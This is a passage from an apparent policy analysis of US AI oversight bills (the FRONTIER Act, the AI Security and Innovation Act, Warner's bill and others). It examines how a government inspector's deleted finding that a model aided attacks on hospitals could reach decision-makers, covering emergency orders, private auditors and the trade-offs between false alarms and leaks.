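| Formal dissent | CAISSI has no known procedure; at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new pace, an answer would come on day 15 or later | No |
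| Scientific integrity complaint | Day 1: it reaches an official chosen by the secretary | Only if the secretary acts |
| Inspector general | Day 9: Congress receives a "seven-day letter", if the inspector general sent it to the secretary by day 2 | Yes, if the secretary acts on reading it |
| Office of Special Counsel | No sure date: the office may forward the disclosure to the secretary | Only if the secretary acts |
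| Congressional committee | Day 1: staff receive the evidence | Only by pressing the secretary or the developer |
| White House office | Day 1, if the informal reporting line works | Yes, if the president's staff take it up |
| Developer | Day 0: its engineers hear the result | Yes |
| Press | Day 1 | Only through public pressure, and the inspector risks prosecution |

Several of these routes lead to the commerce secretary. That helps if the superior acted alone and the secretary would want to know. If the secretary wanted the conclusion removed, he would only learn from the complaint who had objected.

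The inspector general's letter could arrive in time only if the office decided within two days that the deletion was a serious or flagrant abuse. Its investigators would probably want to read the drafts and hear the superior's explanation first. An informal briefing for congressional staff might come sooner.

A congressional committee is the quickest lawful route outside the executive branch. A staff member could call the developer on day 2 and ask whether the company knew about the six successful trials. The developer might then postpone the release to avoid having to explain later why it went ahead. The developer might also reply that the government's report contains no such conclusion, and the committee would have to decide quickly whom to believe.

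The developer may be the best hope. Federal employees can discuss a company's own secrets with it as part of their work, so the inspector could have told the developer's engineers about the result before anyone deleted it. The company would then still have known the result after the deletion changed the government's record. However, a superior could forbid further contact, and a developer racing a competitor might want stronger evidence than ten trials.

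The government can sometimes still act after a model's release. People were already using Fable 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it, and Anthropic disabled it within hours. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so a warning on day 11 comes too late.

### How the FRONTIER Act would handle the case

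The most important of the bills for this example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would let the commerce secretary stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also create a source of warnings outside the government.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The requirement would cover companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. The auditor would assess the company's safety framework and precautions, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and to a new under secretary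 of commerce for AI security at the same time, so no official could edit it before it arrived.

If the auditor determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. CAISSI's inspectors would have no such duty. The bill doesn't mention their unit, and it gives no one a dissent procedure or protection from reprisal. The superior's deletion would therefore stand unless the auditor reached the same conclusion as the inspector.

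The auditor might not know that the model is unsafe. The bill would require it to monitor the developer continuously, but not to test every model before release. The inspector couldn't safely alert it either, because the bill doesn't expressly permit government staff to share a developer's secrets with the auditor.

Suppose the auditor does find the same danger on day 0. What happens next depends on the secretary.

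| Day | If the secretary acts | If the secretary declines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The auditor's deadline for the referral | The same |
| 4 | The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it | The secretary owes nobody an explanation |
| 7 | Four congressional committees must have the order and its basis | Congress need not hear of the referral |
| 10 | The developer can't release the model | The developer can release the model |
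| 14 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | – |
| 49 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | – |

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone, without a technical assessment. He would normally have to hear the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but he could skip that step if the danger was too close to allow it. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

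A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. If his department had published relevant testing methods, he would have to apply them and attach the resulting assessment, which would also go to Congress. This would address much of the five senators' complaint about the June restrictions.

The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement. That is consistent with leaving policy decisions to people elected leaders can remove. The weakness is that there would be almost no record if the secretary turned down a referral. His twice-yearly report to Congress would cover orders, hearings and court cases, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to list rejected referrals.

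State attorneys general who opted in could provide a partial check. They would receive auditors' reports and referrals, apparently including warnings of imminent danger. They could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules on audits and reporting, but couldn't issue an emergency order. A state official might therefore know about a declined warning before any member of Congress did.

Congress might never learn that the secretary had ignored an auditor, although it would always learn when he had restrained a company. The bill could correct this by requiring the same three-day notice for a refusal. The executive branch would have less reason to object to this notice than to reports that bypass the secretary, because he would send it himself.

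The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it might have tried to do in the hospital case. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the secretary declined to act, no other official could restrict the model on the same grounds. The president could still replace the secretary or order him to reconsider.

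### Would the hospital finding qualify?

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as help with a cyberweapon that isn't publicly available. Six successes in ten trials don't establish all of that, so the auditor would also have to judge how many patients an attack could harm, whether the public version's safeguards would hold, and whether an attacker could find the same help elsewhere.

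The auditor must then find that the developer's precautions are inadequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can measure how often a model helps with an attack, but deciding whether its uses in medicine or software justify that danger is a policy judgment. The bill assigns that judgment to the auditor, a private company, before the secretary sees the case. An auditor who thought the benefits were enormous could decide that no referral was needed.

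Auditors would also have mixed incentives. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid raising alarms. But the under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The bill doesn't list false alarms as a reason for revocation. It also protects auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but it doesn't clearly protect them if a developer sues over sales lost to a mistaken warning.

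The under secretary's position is weaker than the title suggests, because the commerce secretary would make the appointment without a Senate vote and the bill doesn't limit dismissal. An under secretary who heard about the deleted finding could order the auditor to do an extra assessment at any time, but one who wanted to keep the job might first ask whether the commerce secretary approved.

The audits would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable auditor received a licence. The emergency power has no such delay, so for a year or more the secretary could have the power to stop a model while no auditor had a duty to warn him about one.

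Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That change could matter in the hospital case, where an auditor might hesitate to call the danger imminent but readily report that the model's safeguards were too weak for release.

### Bills about the testing office itself

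Other bills would write CAISSI's work into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a testing center at NIST for five years and authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's current appropriation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for three years. The table compares the parts of each text that govern testing or emergency orders.

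| Feature | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Testing center at NIST | Testing center under the commerce secretary | Under secretary at Commerce | Risk board at NIST, with tests at the NSA |
| Who chooses its head? | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | The board elects its chair |
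| Limits on removing the head | None | None | None | None, though board members have fixed terms |
| Regular report to Congress | Yearly, from the secretary | Yearly, from the center's director | Yearly on incidents, from the under secretary; twice yearly on orders, from the secretary | None on test results |
| Dissent procedure for inspectors | None | None | None | None |
| Protection from reprisal for inspectors | None | None in the part that creates the center | None | None |

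The draft has a separate section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Its authors left that section out when they turned the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. They also took the auditing program away from the testing center. Under the draft, the center would have licensed the auditors, read their reports and made recommendations to Congress.

None of the yearly reports would help in the hospital case. They would cover budgets, staffing, foreign competition and general trends, and all of them could omit the deleted finding. The draft's report would come from the center's director rather than the secretary, but the draft doesn't bar the secretary or the White House from reviewing it first.

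The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the director release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The director could cite that provision if other officials told the unit to stop publishing, as officials reportedly did in June 2026. However, the secretary could dismiss the director for releasing an evaluation, and information a developer supplied would remain secret unless the developer agreed to its release.

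Both the bill and the draft would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would give the unit a legal way to report in writing without going through the commerce secretary, replacing the informal arrangement that former officials described. A director who agreed with the hospital finding could send it to the president's advisers on day 0. The inspector would have no such right, so the route would not help if the director had made the deletion.

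A confidentiality clause in both texts forbids any government to regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer gives the center. The clause should encourage companies to share more. But if a court treated the results of testing a developer's model as information the developer had provided, the secretary might not be able to base an emergency order on them. If Congress passed this clause together with the FRONTIER Act, the government could find it easier to act on a private auditor's test than on its own test.

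### Moving the test to another department

Warner's bill would guarantee more time and better access. Developers would have to give the NSA's AI security center the model's weights and the software needed to run it, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. After testing, the NSA would give the developer voluntary security advice. A finding that the model was dangerous would not by itself stop the release.

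The inspector in the hospital case would then work for an intelligence agency and lose access to the Office of Special Counsel. The "urgent concern" procedure gives officials 21 days to pass a complaint to the intelligence committees. The bill's minimum access period is also 21 days, so a complaint could reach the committees after the model's release even if the inspector filed it the day after the model arrived.

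The bill's risk board would include outside experts, some from AI companies, and members chosen by five agency heads. It would design tests and recommend good practice, but would not review individual findings. An inspector could point out that a superior had ignored the board's test method, but the bill gives the board no power to receive or decide such a complaint.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing. Developers could not release their most advanced systems without taking part in the department's evaluation program. The energy secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would run the program and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part in the evaluation but not to pass it, so a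 developer that had cooperated could still release the hospital model after a bad result.

### Inspectors with the power to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Six successes in a government test would therefore not count. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it would not cover the hospital model until its release.

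Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), AI companies would need federal charters that expire unless renewed. The government would test high-risk systems at its own isolated sites before they went on sale. Its inspectors could shut a system down in an emergency, so the inspector in the hospital case might not need to persuade anyone.

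If nobody could cancel an inspector's order, that power would let one unelected employee shut down a product with millions of users on the basis of ten trials. But an inspector whose superior could cancel orders without giving reasons would be little better off than today. The published outline leaves open whom the inspectors would answer to, how quickly someone could review an order, and whether Congress would hear of a disagreement.

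### Will any of these bills pass?

None of the bills discussed here had become law by the start of December 2026. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Its supporters would have to introduce it again.

In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into separate bills. Those assigned to the House Science Committee, probably including the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363; House Science Committee, *AI Security and Innovation Act*), had cleared it, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

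The midterm elections changed that plan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed her changes.

Trahan published an outline of the changes on 19 November but no bill text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her version would let states keep stricter safety laws, whereas the July text would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The article adds that her version would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. This is close to what Fathom requested, and it would give the secretary an option between stopping the hospital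 model and doing nothing. Whether inspectors in the new office could object on the record, and whether Congress would learn of a declined warning, depends on the unreleased text.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Warner's bill and the Risk Evaluation Act would also have to be reintroduced in January.

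Congress might pay more attention to inspectors even without a new law. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and federal agencies. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that intends to respond quickly to serious incidents. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, but its members could call a developer or alert a committee chair within a day.

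### False alarms, leaks and missed warnings

Any faster route will pass on some mistaken warnings. Ten trials leave a wide margin of error, and the public version's safeguards might block the attack completely. A mistaken warning could keep a model from users, as the June restrictions did with Fable 5 for up to 18 days. Outsiders still can't tell whether that was a false alarm.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how confident the secretary should be before he acts. Suppose a two-week delay costs $50 million and the hospital attack would cause $1 billion in damage, about the bill's threshold. If the delay is certain to prevent the attack, it is worth imposing when the chance of an attack exceeds 5 percent, since 5 percent of $1 billion is $50 million. If the delay would prevent only half of such attacks, because attackers could turn to another model, the chance must exceed 10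 percent.

These figures leave out the value of lives and the model's possible benefits, including to hospital security staff, who could use it to find weaknesses. They also don't show that a secretary who acted on every 10 percent risk would be wrong about nine times out of ten, even while coming out ahead on average. Few officials could keep their jobs after nine expensive false alarms, so a real secretary would probably wait for much stronger evidence.

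Passing on a warning that a model is unsafe is far less disruptive than stopping its release. If a cleared committee aide or an independent technical reviewer needs only a few hours to read the warning, it can be worth sending even when the inspector is probably wrong. The main danger is that readers will stop paying attention if they receive too many weak warnings. A short statement of the number of trials, the margin of error and the superior's objection would help them decide which warnings deserve urgent work.

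The risk of leaks is a stronger argument for restraint. If each person who receives an attack method has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with five recipients and about 33 percent with 40. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors' reports could go to dozens of state attorneys general as well as federal officials. But the act also requires rules for secure transmission, exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and lets the secretary put sensitive details for Congress in a classified annex.

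Most recipients don't need the method. A committee could question the commerce secretary if it knew only that the model had given working help with an attack on hospitals in six of ten trials, and that someone had deleted the conclusion. The transcripts could stay with the few people who have to check the result.

Missed warnings are harder to count than false alarms. A developer will complain about a needless delay, but people outside the agency may not learn about a deleted finding unless an attack follows and investigators search the files. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Congress could count the orders that proved unnecessary but not the referrals that the secretary had wrongly declined.
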